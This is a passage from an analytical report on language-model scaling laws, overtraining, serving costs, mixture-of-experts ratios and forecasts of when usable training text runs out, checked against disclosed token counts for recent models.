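When S is zero, the condition is the Chinchilla rule. As S grows, the optimal balance has a larger model-size penalty relative to the text penalty, which means training a smaller model on more text. The 3 appears because serving a token takes a third as many operations as training on one.

Sardana and colleagues prove that these equations have no general algebraic solution, and they solve them numerically. But setting both α and β to 0.31, between the published values, gives a good approximation:

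k ≈ (1 + S/3D)^(1/0.31)

The same simplification gives the price of overtraining. Each row of the next table describes a model as good as one trained at the Chinchilla ratio:

| k | Model size | Training tokens | Training compute | Tokens served per training token at which this k is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 1.4 times | 1.04 times | 0.7 |
| 4 | 54% | 2.2 times | 1.16 times | 1.6 |
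| 10 | 39% | 3.9 times | 1.5 times | 3.1 |
| 100 | 21% | 21 times | 4.6 times | 9.5 |

An example from Sardana and colleagues matches the second row. A Chinchilla-style model with 13 billion parameters takes 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train and another 5.2 × 10^22 to serve 2 trillion tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 1.2 trillion training tokens to be as good, roughly twice as many as the larger model. Training it takes 0.7 × 10^22 FLOP more, but serving takes 2.4 × 10^22 less, so total compute is 17% lower.

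Doubling the ratio adds only 4% to training compute and cuts the compute needed for each answer by 28%. Raising k to 100 takes far more training compute, which is worthwhile only if the model will be used heavily. The approximate formula implies that Llama 3 8B has the right ratio for a developer who expects to serve about 140 trillion tokens. For comparison, Villalobos and colleagues quote a report that OpenAI was generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year.

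### From operations to dollars

A served token costs more than an estimate based on operations alone, because a model writes its answer one token at a time and the chips spend most of that time waiting for data from memory. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips use 50% of their arithmetic capacity in training and in reading prompts, but only 1% in writing answers. They also assume that serving uses cheaper chips and parameters rounded to eight bits to speed up the arithmetic. With their prices and typical requests, an average served token costs about 14 times as much as an estimate based on operations alone. Llama 3 8B would then be the right choice at about 10 trillion served tokens, which is less than three months of OpenAI's reported output.

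| Quality to match | Tokens served | Chinchilla-style training tokens | Choice with the fewest operations | Choice with the lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.2 trillion | 0.28 trillion | 5.4 billion on 0.37 trillion (saves 2.6%) | 2.9 billion on 0.93 trillion (saves 34%) |
| 13 billion | 1 trillion | 0.58 trillion | 8.3 billion on 0.97 trillion (8.5%) | 4.3 billion on 3.1 trillion (49%) |
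| 30 billion | 5 trillion | 1.56 trillion | 16.4 billion on 3.3 trillion (16%) | 8.6 billion on 12.1 trillion (58%) |
| 70 billion | 10 trillion | 4.26 trillion | 41.6 billion on 7.9 trillion (12%) | 21.5 billion on 27 trillion (54%) |

In the last row, the cheapest plan cuts the bill from $51.5 million to $23.8 million and needs more than six times as much text. (The Chinchilla-style models in this table have 39 to 61 tokens per parameter instead of 20, because the fitted formula favours more text as models grow.)

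The 1% figure is at the low end of what developers achieve, so these savings are probably overestimated for a busy service that can process many users' requests together. The calculation also requires the developer to predict demand before training starts, and it assumes that text is plentiful. Sardana and colleagues describe their setting as rich in data and short of compute, the opposite of the setting Muennighoff and colleagues studied.

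### Whether the loss keeps falling

All of this relies on a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted almost entirely to runs with fewer than 100 tokens per parameter. By that formula, a model about a tenth of the Chinchilla-optimal size could never match the optimal-size model, however much text it was trained on. Others had suggested a higher minimum size, about 30% of the optimal size.

Sardana and colleagues looked for such a limit by training 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters, with 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter and no repeated text. Loss fell throughout, and average scores on a broad set of tests rose. Only the smallest model reached 10,000, which took 1.5 trillion tokens, and the others stopped at 1,000 or less. At extreme ratios, however, the extra text reduced loss less than the formula predicted when fitted only to runs with ordinary ratios. No version of the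 formula fitted the long runs of the 150-million-parameter model well. The researchers' cost estimates use the original Chinchilla constants, so the most extreme recommendations in the table are probably too optimistic.

At ratios up to 640, the loss is easier to predict. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models on three web datasets. They rewrote the Chinchilla formula in terms of compute C and tokens per parameter M:

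L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η)

Under this formula, overtraining raises the reducible loss by a fixed proportion at every level of compute. The researchers fitted the formula to five small runs, only one of them overtrained, and used it to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. The prediction was within 0.7% of the actual loss (a few percent of the reducible loss), although training that model took 300 times as much compute as the five runs together.

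The same experiments support the view that mild overtraining makes a model only slightly worse for the compute used, since models trained on 10, 40 and 80 tokens per parameter were all close to the best for their compute. Scores on individual tests were harder to predict than the average. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model at the Chinchilla ratio, the predicted average error over 17 tasks was within 3% of the measured value, but the prediction for HellaSwag alone was off by 26% to 82%, depending on the training data.

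### When a factor of 100 can pay

Sardana and colleagues treat the number of served tokens as given. In an appendix to the 2024 forecast, Villalobos and colleagues let it depend on the model's quality and price. Their developer sells I tokens at price P and maximises

profit = I × (P − 2N) − 6ND

with demand given by

I = I₀ × (reducible loss)^(−r) × P^(−h)

Training and serving share one compute budget. The constant r sets how strongly customers respond to quality, and h sets how strongly they respond to price. The researchers argue that r must be at least about 7. Reducible loss falls roughly as the 0.15 power of compute, so spending more on training would not increase profit if r were smaller.

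| r | h | Most profitable k |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.1 | close to 1 |
| 7 | 2 | about 5 |
| 10 | 2.4 | rises with compute, about 100 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP |

The price response determines how much a developer gains from a model that is cheaper to serve. If compute were unlimited, a seller facing this demand would charge a fixed multiple of the serving cost. Halving the model's size at the same quality would then raise the profit from serving by 7% when h is 1.1, double it when h is 2, and multiply it by 2.6 when h is 2.4.

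Villalobos and colleagues chose these constants to explore the possibilities and did not estimate them from sales. They consider a k of 5 reasonable. The model therefore shows that a factor of 100 can be profitable under plausible assumptions, but not that it usually is. It also omits the cost of gathering text, which would matter a great deal in the third row. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP needs about 13 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio. The dataset for a fixed amount of compute grows with the square root of k, so a k of 100 requires ten times as many tokens, which is more than the forecast's whole supply of unique tokens after filtering.

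### Sampling several answers

Developers increasingly use extra compute to answer a single question, for example by having the model try it many times. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of s independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^s. Suppose a large model solves a problem 30% of the time and a model a tenth its size solves it 10% of the time. Ten attempts with the small model take as much compute as one with the large model, and at least one succeeds 65% of the time.

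Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added this choice to the scaling law. They fixed one compute budget for training, 6ND, and another for each token of the answer, 2Ns, where s is the number of attempts, so a smaller model gets more attempts. They estimated the best model in two ways. The first added a term for attempts, G/s^γ, to the Chinchilla loss, and the second modelled how the chance of success varies between questions. Both gave a best model far smaller and more overtrained than the Chinchilla law does, and the second gave the more extreme result.

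The group fitted these laws to 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model trained on roughly 3,100 tokens per parameter succeeded on 49.9% of the questions with about 27 attempts each. The best Chinchilla-style model trained with the same compute had 455 million parameters. It had enough compute for only about two attempts per question and succeeded on 27.3%.

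The overtrained models did best on all eight tests, but on three of them even the top score was below 2%, so those three results are weak evidence. Roberts and colleagues also count a question as solved if any attempt is correct, but a user benefits only if there is a way to identify the correct one, such as running a program to see whether it works.

The value of extra attempts may also change with scale. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that on coding problems, the pass rate improves faster with more attempts for models trained with more compute. The first of the two laws by Roberts and colleagues does not include this effect. All the models they compare have equal training compute, so the effect would not necessarily favour larger ones, but it makes it hard to infer the best ratio for a much bigger budget from such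 small models.

### The ratios in published models

The following ratios are calculated from the developers' parameter and token counts. For dense models, the last two columns are the same.

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 2 trillion | 290 | 290 |
| Gemma 7B (2024) | 6 trillion | 860 | 860 |
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 8 trillion | 890 | 890 |
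| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 15 trillion | 210 | 210 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 36 trillion | 1,600 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 32 trillion | 2,500 | 110 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 33 trillion | 670 | 21 |

Roberts and colleagues describe the figures for Llama 2 and Gemma as multiples of the recommended ratio, but the figures are tokens per parameter. The actual multiple, k, is 14 for Llama 2 7B and 43 to 44 for the two Gemma models.

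Meta trained all three Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so k falls from 94 for the smallest to 2 for the largest. Villalobos and colleagues expect this pattern, because the drawbacks of overtraining are greatest for models near the limit of a developer's compute. A developer who already uses all the available chips can't use 4.6 times as much compute for training, so a high k would mean accepting a worse model. The ratios of small models are therefore weak evidence of how far developers will overtrain their largest ones.

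### Models that use only some of their parameters

The last three models in the table are mixture-of-experts models. Many of their layers contain several alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The number of parameters used for a given token, called active parameters, determines the compute needed for training and serving. The total number determines how much memory the model needs and also affects how much it can learn. DeepSeek (2026) reports 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so its k is 34 by the active count and 1 by the total count. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the Chinchilla ratio from dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, so it doesn't show which count is right.

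Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted a law to more than 280 models, both dense and mixture-of-experts, with up to 5 billion total parameters. With more experts, the best model for a given training budget has fewer active parameters and sees more text:

| Training compute | Dense, tokens per parameter | 8 experts, tokens per active parameter | 32 experts, tokens per active parameter |
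|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 5.7 | 17 | 37 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 5.1 | 12 | 20 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 4.7 | 8 | 11 |

The direction of this result is more useful than the levels, since the group's best ratio for dense models is about 5 tokens per parameter instead of Chinchilla's 20. The effect shrinks as compute grows. With 32 experts, the best ratio is 6.5 times the dense one at the smallest budget and 2.4 times at the largest. If it kept shrinking at that rate, the effect would disappear by about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The law alone therefore can't justify that model's 670 tokens per active parameter.

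Limited memory gives developers another reason to train on more text. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculate that a model with E experts, for E up to eight, will beat a compute-optimal dense model of the same total size if it trains on E times as much text. For example, a four-expert model with 1.1 billion total parameters and 32 billion training tokens should beat a dense model of that size trained on 8 billion tokens. The four-expert model also needs 61% fewer operations per token at inference.

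Other studies support different ratios. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), accuracy on reasoning tasks peaked at about 20 tokens per total parameter and fell above and below that ratio, though the number of active experts also mattered. By that standard, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is close to the best ratio and Qwen3-235B is well above it. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) instead recommends increasing text in step with active parameters, and finds that adding experts mostly changes the constants in the scaling law. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), which draws on 446 experiments, finds that the best share of active parameters falls as the total grows, so developers can't assume a fixed ratio between active and total parameters.

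The active parameter count matters more than the total for estimating the demand for text, whichever ratio turns out to be best, because the forecast converts compute into text and compute depends on active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10^25 FLOP to train. The forecast's formula gives a little under 6 trillion tokens for that much compute, but DeepSeek used 33 trillion.

DeepSeek's two models also show that extra computation at answer time can't fully replace parameters. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on almost as much text as V4-Pro. With more computation at answer time, it roughly matches V4-Pro on reasoning, but it does worse on tests of knowledge and on the hardest multi-step tasks. A developer who wants a model to know many facts therefore has less reason to make it small.

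### Harder to fine-tune

The calculations so far apply to a model that has only been trained on general text. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions with good answers. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning can cancel the benefit of extra general text.

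"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" fine-tuned saved copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, from different points in its training, using the same instructions for each. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the copy from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the copy from 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and 2% lower on science questions. It did only about as well as a copy from 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of the training text had not helped for this use.

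The researchers attribute the decline to growing sensitivity. When they added random noise of a fixed size to a model's parameters, the damage was greater the longer the model had been trained. At first the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, but eventually the damage from a given change outweighs the improvement. Fine-tuning had the same effect in models of 15 to 90 million parameters trained from scratch. Each of these models had its own complete learning rate schedule, whereas the OLMo copies came from a single run, in which the falling learning rate could have affected the comparison. Gentler fine-tuning delays the harm, but the model then learns less from the new examples.

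It is unclear whether this affects widely used models. OLMo-1B began to decline after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no decline at 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. Llama 3 8B's ratio of tokens to parameters is between those two.

Roberts and colleagues partly addressed this concern by fine-tuning their models on three of the tests and estimating the best ratio again. The new estimate was somewhat lower, as Springer and colleagues' results would suggest, but still far above the Chinchilla ratio. An overtrained model with 84 million parameters succeeded on 66.8% of science questions, against 57.6% for the best Chinchilla-style model. But the overtrained models had more attempts at each question, which can make up for damage from fine-tuning, so this result is compatible with the decline that Springer and colleagues measured.

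### Harder to compress

Developers also cut serving costs by quantizing models, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits. In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Kumar and colleagues found that quantizing a finished model raises its loss more if it was trained on more text, and less if it is larger. At a high enough ratio of text to parameters, or with few enough bits, further training makes the quantized model worse even though the original keeps improving. They suggest that longer training packs more information into each parameter, so the same rounding does more damage.

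According to *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024), a separate study by Ouyang and colleagues also found that larger or undertrained models withstand low precision better, while fully trained ones lose significant performance.

This weakens the economic case for overtraining, because Sardana and colleagues assume that rounding parameters to eight bits doesn't reduce quality. Below eight bits, the best choice of model size could change. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at eight bits takes up as much memory as a 16-billion-parameter model at four bits. If overtraining means that the smaller model can't be rounded below eight bits, but the larger one can be rounded to four, the smaller model no longer saves memory.

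Developers can reduce the damage by simulating low precision during training so that the parameters adapt to it, but some capacity is still lost. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) follows Kumar and colleagues in treating a model trained this way as if it had fewer parameters. DeepSeek used the technique in the later stages of training both V4 models and stores their experts at four bits, even though V4-Flash was trained on about 2,500 tokens per active parameter.

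## Whether overtraining brought the shortage forward

The 2024 forecast puts full use in 2028, assuming developers keep to the Chinchilla ratio. If they overtrain their largest models, they need more text for the same compute and reach full use sooner. How much sooner depends on the overtraining factor k and on how fast training compute grows.

### The effect of k on the date

A model with an overtraining factor of k has 20k tokens per parameter, so N = D/(20k). Putting this into C = 6ND gives C = 6D²/(20k), and therefore

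D = √k × √(20C/6)

At fixed compute, the developer needs √k times as much text, and the model is √k times smaller. Llama 3 70B, for example, took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. At the Chinchilla ratio, that much compute would use 4.6 trillion tokens. Its k is about 11, so Meta needed 3.3 times as many, or 15 trillion.

Full use comes when D equals the effective stock. Solving the same equation for compute shows that this takes k times less compute than at the Chinchilla ratio. If compute grows g-fold a year, it reaches the lower level earlier by

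years sooner = ln k / ln g

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

| k | Tokens needed at fixed compute | Compute at full use | Years sooner, g = 4 | Years sooner, g = 5 | Years sooner, g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 times | 5 × 10^28 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 2.5 × 10^28 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
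| 5 | 2.2 times | 1 × 10^28 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 3.2 times | 5 × 10^27 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 10 times | 5 × 10^26 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

In their blog post, Villalobos and colleagues give dates of 2027 for a k of 5 and 2025 for a k of 100. These are one and three years before their median of 2028, as the formula predicts for fivefold growth.

However, the agreement is partly coincidental. The 2028 median combines two projections, while the dates for overtraining come only from the compute-based one. In the post's chart of three profit-maximising policies, full use falls between 2025 and 2030, and the latest date presumably belongs to the policy closest to the Chinchilla ratio. Measured from 2030, a k of 5 would bring full use forward by three years instead of one. The policies probably also differ in how they divide compute between training and serving, which the formula doesn't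 include.

The compute figures don't quite agree either. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the stock would be fully used at about 6 × 10^27 FLOP when k is 5, but dividing 5 × 10^28 by 5 gives 1 × 10^28. The lower figure fits a stock of about 300 trillion tokens and the higher one a stock of 400 trillion, the two stock sizes given in the post and the paper. The difference equals about four months of compute growth.

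Applying the formula to the whole forecast would also count some overtraining twice, because half of the forecast already includes a continued rise in tokens per parameter (k). That half extends the past growth of datasets, which was 2.4-fold a year. If k stays constant, datasets grow only with the square root of compute, or 2.2-fold a year when g is 5. Growth of 2.4-fold implies that k was rising by about 15% a year (2.4²/5 = 1.15), or by 44% a year if compute grew only fourfold.

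### Why a factor of 100 did not use up the text in 2025

Training runs reached the compute needed for the 2025 date on time. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. It took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to use the whole effective stock at a k of 100. If all of that compute had gone into training on text at that k, Grok 4 would have had about 200 billion parameters and 400 trillion training tokens. That is 11 times the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3-235B, also released in 2025. At the Chinchilla ratio, the same compute would train a model with 2 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens.

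Developers overtrain small models much more than large ones. The compilation in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* gives these medians for dense models:

| Parameters | Training tokens per parameter | k |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 billion | 6,800 | 340 |
| 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 | 52 |
| 10 to 100 billion | 210 | about 10 |

Llama 3.1 405B, which is larger than any of these, has a k of 2. If a developer is at the limit of its compute, overtraining delays its best model. At fivefold growth in compute, the delay is about six weeks for a k of 5 and nearly a year for a k of 100. A laboratory competing to have the best model can accept a delay of six weeks in return for cheaper answers, but probably not a delay of a year.

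Training a small model at a high k doesn't add to the demand for text if the developer has already collected that text for a larger model. Since D grows with the square root of k × C, a small model needs more text than the largest model in its family only if its k × C is greater. Llama 3 8B had 48 times the k of Llama 3.1 405B but about 2% of its compute, so it needed 96% as much text.

The date of the shortage therefore depends on the k of the run with the largest dataset. For the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, the Chinchilla ratio calls for about 11 trillion tokens, and Meta used 15.6 trillion. Overtraining raised the Llama 3 family's demand for data 1.4-fold, enough to bring the shortage forward by about five months. Using Llama 3 8B's k of 94 instead would suggest that demand rose almost tenfold.

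Mixture-of-experts models are the main reason to doubt that k is low for the largest models. Their median in the same compilation is 1,640 tokens per active parameter, which gives a k of 82. In its study of scaling through 2030, Epoch AI noted that such sparse models could use up the stock with a tenth of the compute or less. For example, if a model has a tenth of its parameters active and is trained on 20 tokens per total parameter, it is trained on 200 tokens per active parameter, so k is 10. Epoch AI left this out of its estimate because how sparse models scale is poorly understood, and efficient ones might need less text.

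DeepSeek-V4-Pro is close to that pattern, with 21 tokens per total parameter and a k of 34 when calculated from its active parameters. With the same k, a developer would reach full use at 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is only three times the compute of Grok 4 and 2.2 years ahead of the 2028 date. It is unknown whether the largest closed models resemble DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The compilation covers only models whose developers state both counts, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained with about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute.

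### How much of the demand repetition can meet

Overtraining also makes repetition less harmful, which reduces the extra demand for unique text. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, the critical epoch count rose with the number of training tokens per parameter. This count is the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones.

Suppose a developer always trains for that many epochs. At 20 tokens per parameter, the fitted formula gives 5.5 epochs. The first counts in full and the other 4.5 count half, so each unique token supplies 3.3 effective tokens. At 300 tokens per parameter, the formula gives 10.6 epochs and each unique token supplies 5.8 effective tokens, or 1.8 times as many. The developer needs 3.9 times as many tokens at the higher ratio, so it needs 2.2 times as much unique text.

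| Tokens per parameter | Tokens needed at fixed compute | Critical epoch count | Effective data per unique token | Unique text needed | Years sooner without extra repetition | Years sooner with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 times | 5.5 | 3.3 | 1 times | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.2 times | 8.2 | 4.6 | 1.6 times | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 3.2 times | 9.6 | 5.3 | 1.9 times | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 times | 10.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 times | 1.7 | 1.0 |

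Repetition thus offsets about 0.7 of the 1.7 years at the highest ratio, leaving somewhat more than half of the effect. These figures are calculated from a fit to small models, and no one has checked them on a large one. With the rounded measured counts of about 4.5 and 10 epochs, the demand for unique text rises by a factor of 1.9 instead of 2.2.

The offset can't grow much beyond half, because the tokens needed rise as the 0.5 power of k, while the critical epoch count rises only as the 0.24 power. But this limit depends on how the developer decides when to stop repeating data. A developer who tolerates a fixed rise in loss can increase the epochs almost as fast as √k. By the formula for excess loss, a tolerance of 0.01 bits per byte allows 3.7 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and 12.9 at 300. The extra epochs meet nearly all the extra demand for tokens, so the unique text needed rises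 by only 12%.

A fixed tolerance is too loose for the overtrained model, though. Extra text improves such a model only slightly, so a loss of 0.01 cancels a larger share of the benefit. Chai and Xiong therefore define the critical count by the value of a repeated token.

Other measurements partly support the offset. Qin and colleagues found that repeated tokens lose value with longer training, in which case repetition would offset nothing. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* used a similar law and found the reverse. Its R\*, the constant that sets how slowly repeats lose value, is

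R\* = 14.6 × (unique tokens per parameter / 100)^0.45

This gives 5.7 at 12.5 unique tokens per parameter and 27 at 400. The difference is modest over four epochs, since the repeated text is worth 3.3 times its unique size in the first case and 3.8 times in the second. The difference matters more over more epochs, but the experiments stopped at four.

The researchers fitted the law to models of 60 to 271 million parameters, and it predicted the losses of a 778-million-parameter model to within 0.3%. They tuned the weight decay, as Qin and colleagues did, so tuning alone can't explain why the two groups found opposite trends. On balance, the evidence now suggests that overtrained models tolerate more repetition.

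The same study tested latent feedback, another way to reduce the amount of text a small model needs. It adds the model's final internal state for one token to the input for the next, a connection that ordinary models lack. This lets a model of the same size make more use of the preceding text. Training takes 20% to 27% more compute per token, but generating a token takes about the same amount.

The text savings from feedback grow with overtraining. With two epochs and 12.5 unique tokens per parameter, a 134-million-parameter model with feedback matched an ordinary model that had 1.12 times as much unique text. At 200 unique tokens per parameter, it matched an ordinary model that had 1.88 times as much. An overtrained model is limited more by its size than by its text, so extra capacity replaces a lot of text. But when the developer can choose the model size, spending the same compute on a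 slightly larger ordinary model gives a lower loss. Overtraining less is therefore the better way to save text, unless the developer needs the smaller model to keep serving costs low.

### Stopping overtraining as a reserve

A developer who reaches full use early can stop overtraining. Suppose it has used 1 × 10^28 FLOP to train a model of 4 trillion parameters on the whole effective stock of 400 trillion tokens, a k of 5. A year later it has five times the compute and can train a model of 20 trillion parameters on the same text, returning to the Chinchilla ratio at 5 × 10^28 FLOP. A developer who had never overtrained would have reached the same point on the same date.

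Overtraining therefore brings forward the date when the text is fully used, but not the date when a lack of text makes training inefficient. Returning to the Chinchilla ratio takes k times as much compute, and compute takes ln k / ln g years to grow that much, which is exactly how early full use came. However, the new model costs the developer five times as much per answer to serve.

After that, the developer can continue into undertraining, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate is worth up to two orders of magnitude of normal scaling. The returns fall quickly on the way to that plateau. If the text is fixed and the model becomes x times larger, only the model-size half of the reducible loss shrinks:

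share of the reducible loss left = (1 + x^(−0.31)) / 2

Comparing this with normal scaling, under which the reducible loss falls as the −0.155 power of compute, gives the amount of normal scaling that would achieve the same loss:

| Extra compute, all spent on a larger model | Reducible loss left | Equivalent normal scaling | Time at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 74% | 7 times | 1.4 years |
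| 100 times | 62% | 22 times | 2.9 years |
| 1,000 times | 56% | 43 times | 4.3 years |
| no limit | 50% | 88 times | |

The last row shows the plateau, at just under two orders of magnitude. The first tenfold increase in compute helps nearly as much as it would with unlimited text, but going from 100 to 1,000 times the compute brings only a twofold gain. Villalobos and colleagues expect this to last 3 to 6 years, and the 6-year figure allows for compute growth of only about threefold a year.

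The estimate depends heavily on the loss formula's constants, which Villalobos and colleagues took from the 2024 replication attempt. With the original Chinchilla constants, a model of 15 trillion parameters trained on 300 trillion tokens has a text penalty 2.7 times its model-size penalty. Removing the model-size penalty entirely would then be worth only about eight times normal scaling.

Epoch AI later calculated that developers could undertrain by up to 3,000 times before the return on extra compute fell to a tenth of its value under Chinchilla scaling. A model undertrained that much would see 0.007 tokens per parameter. The 2.2-billion-parameter model that Lovelace and colleagues trained used 0.7 tokens per parameter, and nobody knows whether the formula holds at a ratio a hundred times lower.

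### Whether good small models delayed the shortage

Overtraining could also have delayed the shortage. If overtrained small models became good enough for most customers, developers may have had less reason to build larger ones, and the largest datasets would have grown more slowly.

Replacing a large model with a small one doesn't save text by itself. Because D grows with the square root of k × C, a run with a tenth of the compute and ten times the k needs the same number of tokens. By the same approximation as before, Llama 3 8B is about as good as a Chinchilla-style model with 37 billion parameters, but Meta trained it on 20 times as much text as that model would need. Overtraining could have delayed the shortage only if it led developers to put off runs that would have needed even more text.

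By the same approximation, a small model can't match a Chinchilla-style one more than about nine times its size, even with unlimited text. If small models now perform as well as models fifty times larger, most of the improvement must have come from something other than more text, such as better filtering, distillation or training after the general text stage. A convincing test would compare models of the same size that differ only in k.

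The continued growth of training compute is evidence against the claim. If customers were content with small models, the largest training runs should have stopped growing, but Epoch AI still estimates growth of about fivefold a year. This evidence isn't conclusive, because developers may be spending more of that compute on training that uses little human text, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the outcomes of its own attempts.

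A slowdown in training on text could have another explanation. The AI news publication Transformer reported in 2025 that companies were said to be getting too little in return for larger pre-training runs. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 that February, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication that he believed OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet. In that account, developers held back because larger models brought too little benefit, and they might have held back even if there had been no good small models.

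Large models that developers trained anyway could help distinguish these explanations. If small models had become good enough, a larger model should still reach the loss that the scaling laws predict, but customers should choose the smaller one for its price. If returns were poor, the larger model should miss the predicted loss or do little better than the smaller one on useful tasks. A lack of good text could also make it miss the predicted loss, so researchers would need to know how many unique tokens developers trained it on and how often they repeated them.

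Testing the claim therefore requires parameter counts, token counts and losses for successive flagship models, and evidence of why a developer cancelled or postponed a larger run. Villalobos and colleagues left GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of their dataset trend because the developers had not reported how much training data they used. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a developer trained on less text because its customers were satisfied, because larger models disappointed, or because it had run short of good text.

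## Projected dataset growth against disclosed token counts

Some developers, mostly those who let others download their models, publish how many tokens they train on. Their counts allow a partial test of the 2022 and 2024 forecasts.

Each forecast makes three claims that should be scored separately: how fast training datasets grow, how much usable text exists, and whether a lack of text will slow progress. The growth claim holds if the largest published token counts stay within the range that the forecasters' growth rate implies. The stock claim fails if developers train on more distinct text than the forecasters thought existed and still get better models from it. The slowdown claim is the hardest to score because it requires evidence that models are improving more slowly and that a lack of text is the reason.

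### What the growth rates predict

The 2024 forecast has datasets growing 2.4-fold a year by the historical trend, or about twofold if they follow compute. Epoch AI also publishes a list of models with a higher growth rate for language datasets, 3.7-fold a year. From the forecast's starting size of 10 trillion tokens, these rates give the following sizes, in trillions:

| Year | 2.4-fold growth | 95% interval for that rate | Doubling | 3.7-fold growth |
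|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2025 | 24 | 19 to 30 | 20 | 37 |
| 2026 | 58 | 35 to 91 | 40 | 137 |
| 2027 | 138 | 65 to 275 | 80 | 507 |

The interval covers uncertainty about the growth rate only, not about the starting size.

At 3.7-fold growth a year, datasets would reach the effective stock of 400 trillion tokens in 2.8 years instead of 4.2. The two rates probably differ because they are based on different sets of models. Epoch AI's list includes about 20 models from 2015 to 2020 with datasets of 2 million words or fewer, when others already used billions. These small early datasets make a fitted line steeper. The largest models in the list support the lower rate. Between GPT-3 in May 2020 (370 billion) and Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 (16 trillion), dataset size grew about 2.5-fold a year.

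### Counts for 2024 and 2025

Most of the counts below come from the same list. The count for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes from its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025).

| Model | Date | Training tokens | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion | text |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 18 trillion | text |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 15 trillion | text |
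| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 trillion | text and images |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 trillion | text |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | text |
| GLM-4.5 | August 2025 | 23 trillion | text |

Epoch AI does not count repeated or synthetic text separately in these figures. It also gives the same 30 trillion tokens for all three Llama 4 models, so that number may apply to the family as a whole rather than to each training run.

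The largest disclosed token count grew exactly 2.4-fold in the year from Llama 3 to Qwen3, matching the forecasters' central rate. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens exceeded the whole projected range for 2025 only because the forecast started too low. Meta had released Llama 3 two months before the forecast appeared, and starting from its 15 trillion tokens would have given 36 trillion for 2025. The match is this exact only by luck, since it depends on two models.

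The typical disclosed token count rose more slowly than the largest one. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, which has 1 trillion parameters, on about as much text as Meta had used for Llama 3 more than a year earlier.

### Counts for 2026

Among the 2026 models considered here, DeepSeek's V4-Pro has the largest reported count, at 33 trillion training tokens. By DeepSeek's count, the corpus held more than 32 trillion tokens, so both V4 models made about one pass through it. The company filtered out mass-produced and templated web text because training on it can degrade a model.

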